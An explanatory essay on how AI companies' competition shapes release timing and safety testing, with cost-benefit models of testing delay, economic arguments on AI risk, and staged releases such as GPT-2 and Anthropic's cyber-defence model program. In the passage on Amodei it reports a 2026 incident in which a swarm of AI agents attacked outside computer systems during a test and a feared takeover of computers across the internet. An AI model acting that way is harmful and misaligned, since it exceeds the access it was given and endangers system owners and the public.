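Google's response to ChatGPT is an early case of a rival's release changing a developer's plans. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google had worked on similar chatbots for years, but had let the public try them only in limited demonstrations. In February 2023 it announced its own chatbot, Bard, and the promotional material contained a factual error about a space telescope. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain the following month. It presented this as a gradual release that would combine outside feedback with its own tests.

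The timing strongly suggests that competition led Google to release Bard earlier, but it doesn't show how much testing Google skipped, if any. Google also learned from ChatGPT's popularity that millions of people wanted a chatbot even if it often made mistakes, and a company can reasonably change its mind after learning that.

By November 2025 the roles had reversed. Google put Gemini 3 into many of its products on the day it released the model, including what it called its fastest deployment ever in Search. Two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and moved resources from other projects to ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Press reports before the launch said OpenAI had planned a date later in December but moved the release up because of its competitors. Some employees had reportedly asked for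 more time to improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

An OpenAI executive told Fortune (2025) that the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but was not the reason for its timing, and that the company had worked on the model for many months. Some customers had been testing it for several weeks, so it would have existed before the memo. Both accounts could be true, because a company can finish a model in November and bring its launch forward by a week or two. The employees reportedly wanted to improve the model, which doesn't mean safety tests were incomplete. The memo also delayed OpenAI's advertising plans, so competition slowed one product while it may have sped up another.

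### How long testers get

The best-known evidence on testing time is a Financial Times report from April 2025. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, but gave testers only days with a newer model, o3 (The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). The Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Its sources thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

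OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee had criticized OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of finished models, and the company replied that the two were nearly identical, The Decoder reported.

Automation could explain part of the drop, since a program can run in hours tests that a team once did by hand. The two periods may also not be comparable, because six months was the whole testing period for GPT-4, whereas "days" was what some testers had with o3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, dates o3's publication to December 2024 and its release to April 16, 2025, so OpenAI had some version of the model for almost four months before release. Either it kept changing the model until late in that period,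 or it could have let testers start earlier.

Automation does not explain why people who ran the tests thought they had too little time and too few resources. Their accounts are fairly good evidence that testing at OpenAI became more rushed, but weaker evidence about the cause. A tester knows the deadline but may only be guessing why a manager set it.

Similar complaints predate o3. Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders over safety, and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Windows Central. That July, employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had "failed" its first test on safety, according to a headline cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). These people knew the company from inside, but those who leave or talk to reporters are probably more dissatisfied than their colleagues.

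Independent testers often get little time at other companies too. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety organization, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2025 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). The European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside groups rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch.

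Competition would matter because a longer evaluation can interfere with a release schedule. But a longer evaluation also takes up staff time, and deeper access risks leaking trade secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think companies can manage both problems with methods that other industries already use. They also note that some recent evaluations gave testers more time and let them read a model's reasoning. A week of outside testing is short, but that alone doesn't show that companies used to allow more.

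Safety documents sometimes come late or leave gaps. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. In its report on o3-mini, OpenAI said that an older model, GPT-4o, could solve a certain biological task after extra training, but according to The Decoder it gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI may not have run the test on them, or may have run it without publishing the result. Either way, customers and regulators had less information about o3-mini when it came out.

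Claims that competition has cut safety testing "by 40–60%" also circulate on machine-written wikis. Such a figure is unreliable without a primary study that names the companies, tests and years compared.

### How often companies release models

Leading models now lose their place quickly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of general capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since early 2024 and that a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. This is good evidence that the race is close. Theoretical models predict that close races make developers less careful, but the index measures only what AI models can do, not how well they were tested.

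Release dates better indicate how fast companies move. The table uses Epoch AI's dates and scores for the main models of two developers, excluding smaller versions and OpenAI's "Pro" versions.

| Developer | Model | Release date | Days since the previous model | Change in index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | 98 | −0.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 28 | +3.9 |
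| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 56 | +2.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 28 | +0.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 | +2.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 75 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 111 | +5.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 | +5.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 70 | +0.8 |
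| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 | +2.0 |

OpenAI took 113 days to go from o3 to GPT-5, which scored 2.9 points higher on the index. On average, its next five releases came 52 days apart and gained 1.7 points each. The company was releasing models about twice as often, but its progress per month rose by only about 30%. Much of the faster release pace could come from dividing progress into smaller steps. The individual steps in the table are rough, though, because Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for a single score is about nine points wide.

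A developer may not need to repeat every test after a small change. If it spends half as long testing each model but releases twice as many, the total time spent on testing stays the same. However, a small change in an average score can hide a large improvement in one dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software. Some changes were also not small. Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost six points higher than its predecessor, which was released only 73 days earlier. The hours that people and machines spent testing each model would be much better evidence than release dates.

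Better tools are another possible cause of faster releases. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's AI agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. With tools like that, a company could release models faster even if it had no rivals. The same tools might speed up safety tests, but they can't shorten a trial that depends on watching how people use a product for several months.

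SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), a blog post from June, tested the researcher Ethan Mollick's suggestion that labs whose AI helps to improve itself should release models faster and faster, and that this was already visible at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else. It found that two labs were speeding up and three were not. If competition alone set the pace, all five should probably have sped up, since they all compete. But competition may affect companies near the front more, so this small count is only a hint that AI tools matter too.

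OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on February 5, 2026. They may have been watching each other's launch plans, but companies that release something every few weeks will sometimes choose the same day by chance.

### Caution that attracts customers

Competition can also reward a company for being careful, or at least for publicly refusing something. In early 2026, Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut back its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use.

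Over the next few days, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Anthropic lost government business by refusing, but apparently gained consumers. Some of them may have downloaded the app simply because they had just heard of Claude, and a few days of downloads do not show whether they stayed or paid. At about the same time, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it promised to delay a dangerous model, so gaining customers by refusing one use did not stop it from loosening another commitment.

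There is also evidence that competition doesn't always force a company to move as fast as it can. Anthropic paused general releases in November 2026 while it had strong rivals, and Amodei has described recruits who joined because of the company's responsible practices. Both examples come from one company, so they can't show how often other companies resist the pressure to hurry.

Safety warnings can also serve a commercial purpose. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that large US labs are warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial advantage. Strict rules could both protect the public and burden those competitors. A company's warnings are therefore weak evidence of its own caution unless it also accepts a setback, such as a later release or a lost contract.

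Anthropic gave outside testers less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and within months its app reached the top of the charts. The company's dispute with the Defense Department made headlines, but few people who download an app know how long outsiders tested the model behind it.

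## Weighing the harm of delay against the harm of haste

Giving testers less than a week is a mistake only if a longer test would have been worth the delay. Delay does harm too, because people go without the product's benefits in the meantime. Whoever sets the release date can compare the harm of delay with the harm of haste in a short calculation. The hardest part is estimating the numbers that go into it.

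### What another month of testing is worth

Suppose a medical AI tool would save 50 lives a month, but has a 2% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would kill 10,000 people after release. If the flaw exists, each month of testing has a 50% chance of finding it, and the developer would then fix it and release the tool immediately.

Releasing the tool today carries a 2% chance of losing 10,000 lives, an expected loss of 200. A month of testing would halve that loss, saving an expected 100 lives, while the delay would lose 50. If the first month finds no flaw, the chance that one exists falls to about 1%, and a second month would save an expected 50.5 lives, still slightly more than the 50 lost to delay. If the second month also finds nothing, a third would save only about 25. The developer should therefore test for two months at most.

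| Longest time the developer would test | Expected lives lost by waiting | Expected lives lost to the flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| One month | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Two months | 99.5 | 50 | 149.5 |
| Three months | 148.75 | 25 | 173.75 |

The second month makes almost no difference to the total. The first matters a great deal, and so does stopping before the third.

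In general, another month of testing is worthwhile as long as

p × d × H > B,

where p is the current chance of a flaw, d is the chance that a month of testing would find it, H is the harm it would do, and B is the benefit lost in a month. Each month without a finding lowers p to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

The tool would make up for its expected loss of 200 lives after four months of use, so releasing it today is better than never releasing it. Today still may not be the best date, since showing that a product's benefits exceed its risks only establishes that it should be released at some point.

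Nobody knows the exact chance of a hidden flaw, but the right length of testing is not very sensitive to it. If the chance is 4% instead of 2%, the developer should test for three months instead of two, because each month of testing halves the remaining risk. The quality of the tests can matter more. If a month of testing would find fewer than a quarter of flaws, even the first month does not justify the 50 lives lost to delay, and the developer should either release the tool now or find better tests. A manager who asks for more time should therefore be able to explain what the testers would do and how likely they are to find something.

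The calculation also shows why a company may stop testing too early. A developer that counted the tool's full benefit but less than half of the harm from a flaw would value the first month of testing at fewer than 50 lives, and would release the tool immediately.

### When users go to a rival

Delaying a tool for testing may not leave people without one, because a rival may offer something similar. Suppose 80% of users would switch to the rival during the delay and stay there, and that the harm from a flaw is proportional to the number of users.

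If the rival's tool is equally good and has the same 2% chance of an undetected flaw, those who switch get the same benefit and run the same risk as if the developer had released its own tool today. The delay affects only the other 20%. Among them, the first month of testing leads to 10 deaths from delay and prevents 20 in expectation, and the second leads to 10 and prevents 10.1. The stakes are a fifth as large, but the developer should still test for two months. Losing customers seriously hurts the company, but it doesn't harm the patients.

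A riskier rival can reverse the decision. If the rival's tool has a 4% chance of a flaw, the users who switch face an expected loss of 320 lives instead of 160. The delay saves only about 10 lives among those who stay, so it does more harm than good. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the rival's chance of a flaw passes about 2.1% if 80% of users switch, or about 6.5% if 10% switch.

If a delay would send users to a rival's more dangerous product, a developer has a legitimate reason to release early, but this reasoning is also a convenient excuse. Two companies can each believe that the other is more reckless and both release untested products as a result. Anyone judging the excuse should ask for evidence of how many users would switch and how much more dangerous the rival's product is. They should also ask whether an early release would make the rival hurry, which would expose more people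 to a poorly tested product.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The example so far assumes that the flaw would kill 10,000 people whatever anyone does after release. If the developer could spot the problem and withdraw the tool after 1,000 deaths, the expected loss would be 20 lives, and the first month of testing would save only 10 of those. The developer should in that case release the tool at once and watch it closely. Waiting is therefore more valuable when the harm is irreversible.

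Economists use the term option value for what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. With the irreversible flaw, being able to test before release reduces the expected loss from 200 lives to 149.5, so the option value is about 50 lives. It is zero if the developer would learn nothing while waiting or would release the tool whatever the tests found.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy, in which each industry can keep using an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology proves disastrous, some of the industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt the new technology when its yearly gain from doing so exceeds the chance of a disaster that year, multiplied by the chance of being unable to switch back and the harm that would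 result.

One example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, which would take 20 years on average to appear. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. If a disaster happened, half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it, with yearly damage of one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

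If a new technology improves 1.8 points a year faster, adoption should take almost 60 years. By the paper's formula, about 78% of the economy should be using the slower-improving technology after 40 years, compared with only 30% for the faster-improving one. A better technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and the damage keeps growing in industries that cannot stop using it. Rapid growth also puts so much of the technology's value in the distant future that a delay of a few years loses relatively little of it. When damages are smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

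The example is about adoption across an economy, so it doesn't show that a developer should hold an AI model back for decades. The best objection to applying it to a release is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume society learns at the same rate however few industries use the technology. But Epic's sepsis tool looked accurate until hospitals used it. If a flaw shows up only in use, people learn little by waiting, and a small trial is better than either a full release or no release. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning, and that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

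The economist Joshua Gans argues that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting their technology in advance. His argument is less convincing for the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the damage.

### How much danger is growth worth?

Some people expect AI to make everyone far richer, so each year of waiting would mean giving up large gains. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction such growth could justify. If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance of extinction, people should keep using it until a year of life is worth more than ten times what a person consumes in a year, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

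If AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, how soon people should stop using it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If every doubling of consumption improves their lives by the same amount, they should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls off faster, at a rate economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, they should not use AI at all in either case. Jones made up these yearly risks to show how the trade-off works.

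Longer lives can justify much more risk than higher consumption can, because a very rich person gains little from more money but a lot from another century of life. In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk once, when they start using AI. Under the more cautious assumption about consumption, they should accept a risk of up to about 5% for faster growth alone. If AI also halved the death rate, they should accept up to 29%.

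A 29% risk does not by itself justify starting now. If a year of safety work would reduce the risk to 20%, starting today could be much worse than starting next year. Jones leaves the option to delay out of the calculations but mentions that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extended the model to allow for a pause, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that pausing was best in some of the cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) concludes that a rational person would spend heavily on reducing extinction risk, and in some cases would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

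### The people who die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that this makes building superintelligence more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than Russian roulette. Waiting for a better surgeon can be reasonable, but the patient may die in the meantime.

The calculation counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy above what it would be if it were never launched, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, which is more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

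Bostrom then lets the risk fall while people wait. The table gives a selection of the waiting times that maximize life expectancy.

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
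| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These results follow the same logic as the two months of testing. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting saves about two people in every hundred from a failed launch. During that year, two or three in every hundred die of other causes, though the launch would have killed some of them anyway. The lives saved and lost nearly balance, so a short wait is enough. If safety progress is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the starting risk is extreme. If it is very fast, it soon removes most of the risk.

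The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. People make a similar argument about the road deaths that occur while we wait for better self-driving cars. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) that even a small drop in economic growth has an enormous effect if it lasts. If an economy grows by 1.5% a year instead of 2%, its people are 22% poorer after 50 years than they would have been.

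These arguments show that waiting does some harm, but not that every delay does great harm. A single two-month delay to an economy growing at 2% makes people only about 0.3% poorer at any later date, because growth then continues at its old rate. Delaying a chatbot by a month loses only the lives that the chatbot would have saved, not all five million that end in a month. New medicines also need clinical trials and time to reach patients. If slow organizational change limits AI's effects, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect, releasing a model a month earlier may bring its benefits forward by much less than a month.

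Bostrom's results also depend heavily on what counts as a good outcome. A 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97 people in every 100 have the same effect on average life expectancy, but few people would accept the second so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. Some of the considerations Bostrom adds in later calculations change the answer dramatically. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately when all years of life count equally, but to wait 29 years when people give each year 3% less weight than the year before.

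The calculations also leave out future generations. If people who might live in the distant future count as much as those alive today, extinction would be vastly worse than the deaths of the present population. Bostrom explicitly acknowledges this omission and doesn't draw policy conclusions from the calculations alone. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström nevertheless calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

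However, Bostrom is more cautious about release dates than the 97% figure suggests. He summarizes his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. Once the system exists, researchers can test it and use it to help with safety work, so a month of delay then should reduce risk more than a month of delay earlier would. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

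Amodei wants to slow down sooner because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work on models like today's, before AI systems reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. The disagreement is partly about when researchers learn fastest and partly about when the danger begins. A pause before deployment is safe only if the finished system is safe to keep and study. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems during a test. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet. If he is right, some of the delay has to come before the most dangerous system is built.

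### Danger that builds up while people wait

Waiting can also increase some of the dangers it is meant to reduce. State risk is danger that builds up for as long as a capability exists, while transition risk comes from each step to a stronger capability. A model that can find flaws in software creates state risk, because criminals could steal or misuse it at any time. Training a stronger successor creates transition risk, because the new model may behave in unexpected ways. Slowing down gives researchers time to make the next step safer, but it prolongs exposure to existing dangers.

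In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work reduces the risk of the launch by more than other dangers add in that year. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* defines the value of a month as the net reduction in danger from waiting one more month. This value can be negative.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress often makes humanity safer in the long run. Their argument starts from the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that today's technology has a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and that much safer technology will eventually replace it. The total chance of disaster before then is about 9.5% if the replacement takes 100 years and about 4.9% if it takes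 50. If progress stops and the hazard rate stays at 0.1%, disaster is certain sooner or later.

They also expect people to spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. The hazard rate can therefore rise at first and fall later, as some kinds of pollution do when countries develop. In one of their examples, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises humanity's chance of long-term survival from about 65% to just under 66%. The hazard rate is higher right after the leap, but the total risk is lower because the world skips ten years of exposure.

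Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work to argue that going faster is often safer. Their own argument is narrower, because it is about speeding up technology across the board. They note that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may do more good than speeding up both. They do not analyze speeding up AI while defenses stay the same.

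Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion is also weaker for transition risk. Speed doesn't change the total risk if each new technology is equally dangerous however fast it arrives, but going faster can increase the total if introducing several at once makes each more dangerous. The second case may describe AI better if new models arrive before researchers understand the old ones. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping technology forever, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to test one model for two more months.

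The benefit of wealth depends on people spending more on safety. In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the argument, Carl Shulman replied that fear of falling behind a rival can lead even very rich countries to build dangerous technology. One of the philosopher David Thorstad's objections in *Summary: High risk, low reward* is that governments may not choose the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result. They also say that their argument doesn't justify leaving risky technologies unregulated, or support Andreessen if he thinks society should never give up much for safety.

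### Whether a pause stores up a larger jump

A pause in training doesn't stop companies from building data centers or researchers from finding better methods. Developers can use the added computing power and better methods when training resumes. If a developer's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the developer will have four times as much after a one-year pause. Bostrom warns that AI could then advance explosively, and that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

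The worry about a sudden jump in capability is strongest for a complete stop that ends abruptly. A developer that slows down can still release intermediate models, and one that pauses can resume gradually instead of using all its new computing power at once. Safety research also accumulates during a pause. Whether the jump is more dangerous than steady progress depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the stored-up capability, and nobody has measured this.

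Bostrom points out that if a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. A temporary pause can also become permanent if people find a new reason to extend it each time it is due to end. Deciding in advance what work the pause is for, and which results would end it, reduces both dangers.

Some of that work has to happen outside the developer. According to *Radical Optionality*, governments that act too early may write bad rules or stifle innovation, while those that act too late may no longer be able to do much. It proposes that governments start building the capacity to govern AI now, before they know which rules they will need. Amodei adds that the public needs time to debate how AI should be used.

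Delay gives institutions time to prepare, but they may not use it. Legislators may ignore a problem until a product is on sale, and a hospital can't rehearse with a tool it has never seen. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Resilience reduces the harm a flaw can do. A month's delay in releasing a model that can find security holes, for example, is worth much more if software companies spend the month fixing them.

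### Who gains and who bears the risk

Adding up lives saved and lost hides that the gains and losses may fall on different people. Bostrom observes that old, sick or poor people have more reason than young, comfortable people to want superintelligence soon, because they may not live to see a later launch or because they have less to lose from a failed one. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore strengthens the case for speed. Jones likewise finds that poor people should be willing to gamble more than rich people for higher living standards.

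That conclusion assumes that the benefits would reach the poor and the sick. A new treatment may take years to get to a poor country, whereas a global catastrophe would affect everyone there immediately. A developer who cites patients in poor countries as a reason to hurry should be able to show when those patients would get the product and at what price.

Consent also matters to this comparison. A patient with an incurable disease can choose to try an experimental tool. Someone whose bank or power supply fails because criminals misused a new model never had that choice. This is a reason to demand more safety when a product endangers people who don't use it, even if it would prevent more deaths than it causes. The best reply is that people who die waiting did not choose the delay either. But a developer can often give willing patients access without exposing everyone else, which partly answers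 both objections.

Companies have little reason to make that distinction if they don't bear the harm they cause to outsiders. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that the first industries to adopt a technology may be those where it does the most damage to the public, because the damage falls on other people. Their example is AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax at the same rate for every industry can't correct this order. They suggest letting low-risk industries adopt the technology freely while keeping it out of the most dangerous ones until it has a better safety record.

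The hospital with the triage assistant can separate its patients in the same way by starting with adults, but nobody can divide the risk like that for a model that criminals could use against anyone.

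## Planning a staged release of a general-purpose model

A developer that can't confine a model's danger to one group of people can still decide who gets the model first, what they may do with it, which results are required before others get access, and how to withdraw it if something goes wrong. OpenAI made an early attempt at staged release in 2019 with a model that wrote paragraphs of text, and by 2026 Anthropic was using the approach for a model that could break into computers.

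### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or flood social media with abuse, so it released the model in stages, from the weakest version to the strongest. The first version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

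According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped a staged release would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Outside partners studied the model alongside OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI also published samples of text from all four versions so that others could train people and software to recognize machine-written text. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it published the two largest versions partly because it had found minimal evidence of misuse and had learned more about the model's benefits.

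This doesn't show whether the staged release prevented any harm. GPT-2 may have been too weak to help a propagandist much, in which case publishing everything in February would have gone just as well. OpenAI also couldn't take back a version once it was released. If serious misuse had appeared in June, it could have withheld the larger versions, but the 355-million-parameter version would have stayed in circulation.

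A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the model on its own machines, as long as nobody steals it. In 2022, Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights. Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days later. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a more controlled approach, in which people use a system through a cloud service and the developer prevents them from modifying or reverse engineering it. For the next stage, the developer can then add users or remove restrictions while keeping the same model, and can reverse either change.

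### The first users of Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, though Anthropic had not set out to train it for hacking. Given a program and a short instruction, the model could guess where the program might fail, test the guess and write code to exploit the flaw. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

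On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to offer this model to the public and would instead give it to defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the program, whose launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

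Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others depend on, so that one repair would protect many people. It expected them to use the model for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own and open-source software and staging mock attacks on their systems. It offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic set no date for the end of this stage. On June 2, it added about 150 organizations to it in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the defenders an informal deadline by predicting that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

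Anthropic then gave a small group of vetted partners access to Mythos 5, an updated model. On October 6, it moved Glasswing's members into a larger program with three levels of access, open to applications from any qualifying security team. Access became less exclusive over time, although the US government temporarily interrupted access to Mythos 5.

The public version is Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while vetted security teams and biologists can apply for Mythos. This restricts what people can use the model for as well as who can use it, because the public can use it for ordinary programming without getting its full ability to write exploits.

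### What the defenders fixed

In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic (2026) reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed only 75 by the time of the update. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

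The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to take its results on trust. That was partly because software makers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and that period had not ended. But progress was still slow after nearly five months, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's 26,153 findings with its public ledger. Only about a tenth had reached a maintainer, and the ledger marked 202 as fixed, though Anthropic's dashboard listed 421.

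Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, also found that Claude had overestimated how serious the flaws were. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high.

Large companies did better. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 Glasswing companies and organizations with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. Before launch, the Glasswing group published about 29 flaws each per month. Access to the model was associated with about 36 more per month, an increase of roughly 120%. The number of published flaws that could do a lot of damage rose even faster, and the companies took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported.

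The size of the effect is uncertain. When Mosk compared the Glasswing group with 26 large non-Chinese firms instead, the increase was only about 40%. That comparison had to stop in May, when the effect was still growing, because some of those firms may have gained access in June. Chinese firms are a cleaner comparison in one way, since none could join, but they are smaller and follow different disclosure rules.

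Publishing a flaw also reveals it to attackers, but Mosk found no sign that they benefited. The share of the Glasswing group's flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds from its earlier level of 1.4%. However, the number they exploited did not change in the comparison with large non-Chinese firms. If the number of published flaws more than doubles and the number exploited stays the same, the share falls by more than half. The study is therefore better evidence that the extra disclosures did no harm than that attacks became rarer.

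Microsoft can assign paid engineers to fix its own code, but much open-source software depends on volunteers facing thousands of unsolicited reports of flaws. A developer planning a staged release should therefore choose first users who can repair the flaws they find, and pay for repairs to other software. Otherwise, giving first users more time before the wider release will mostly add to the number of known flaws that nobody has fixed.

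### How long a head start should last

An attacker only has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write and test a repair, send it out and wait for people to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race for a developer that can give its new model to defenders first. When both sides got each new model at the same time, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the modeled frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left defenders hardly better off. Giving defenders Mythos Preview first brought the frequency back to 0.27.

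The best head start in that model was 24 weeks, but it falls to 12 weeks with one flaw to fight over instead of two. The result also depends on estimates of what each AI model can do, which Landolt and colleagues took from GPT-5.1 playing the parts of five security experts.

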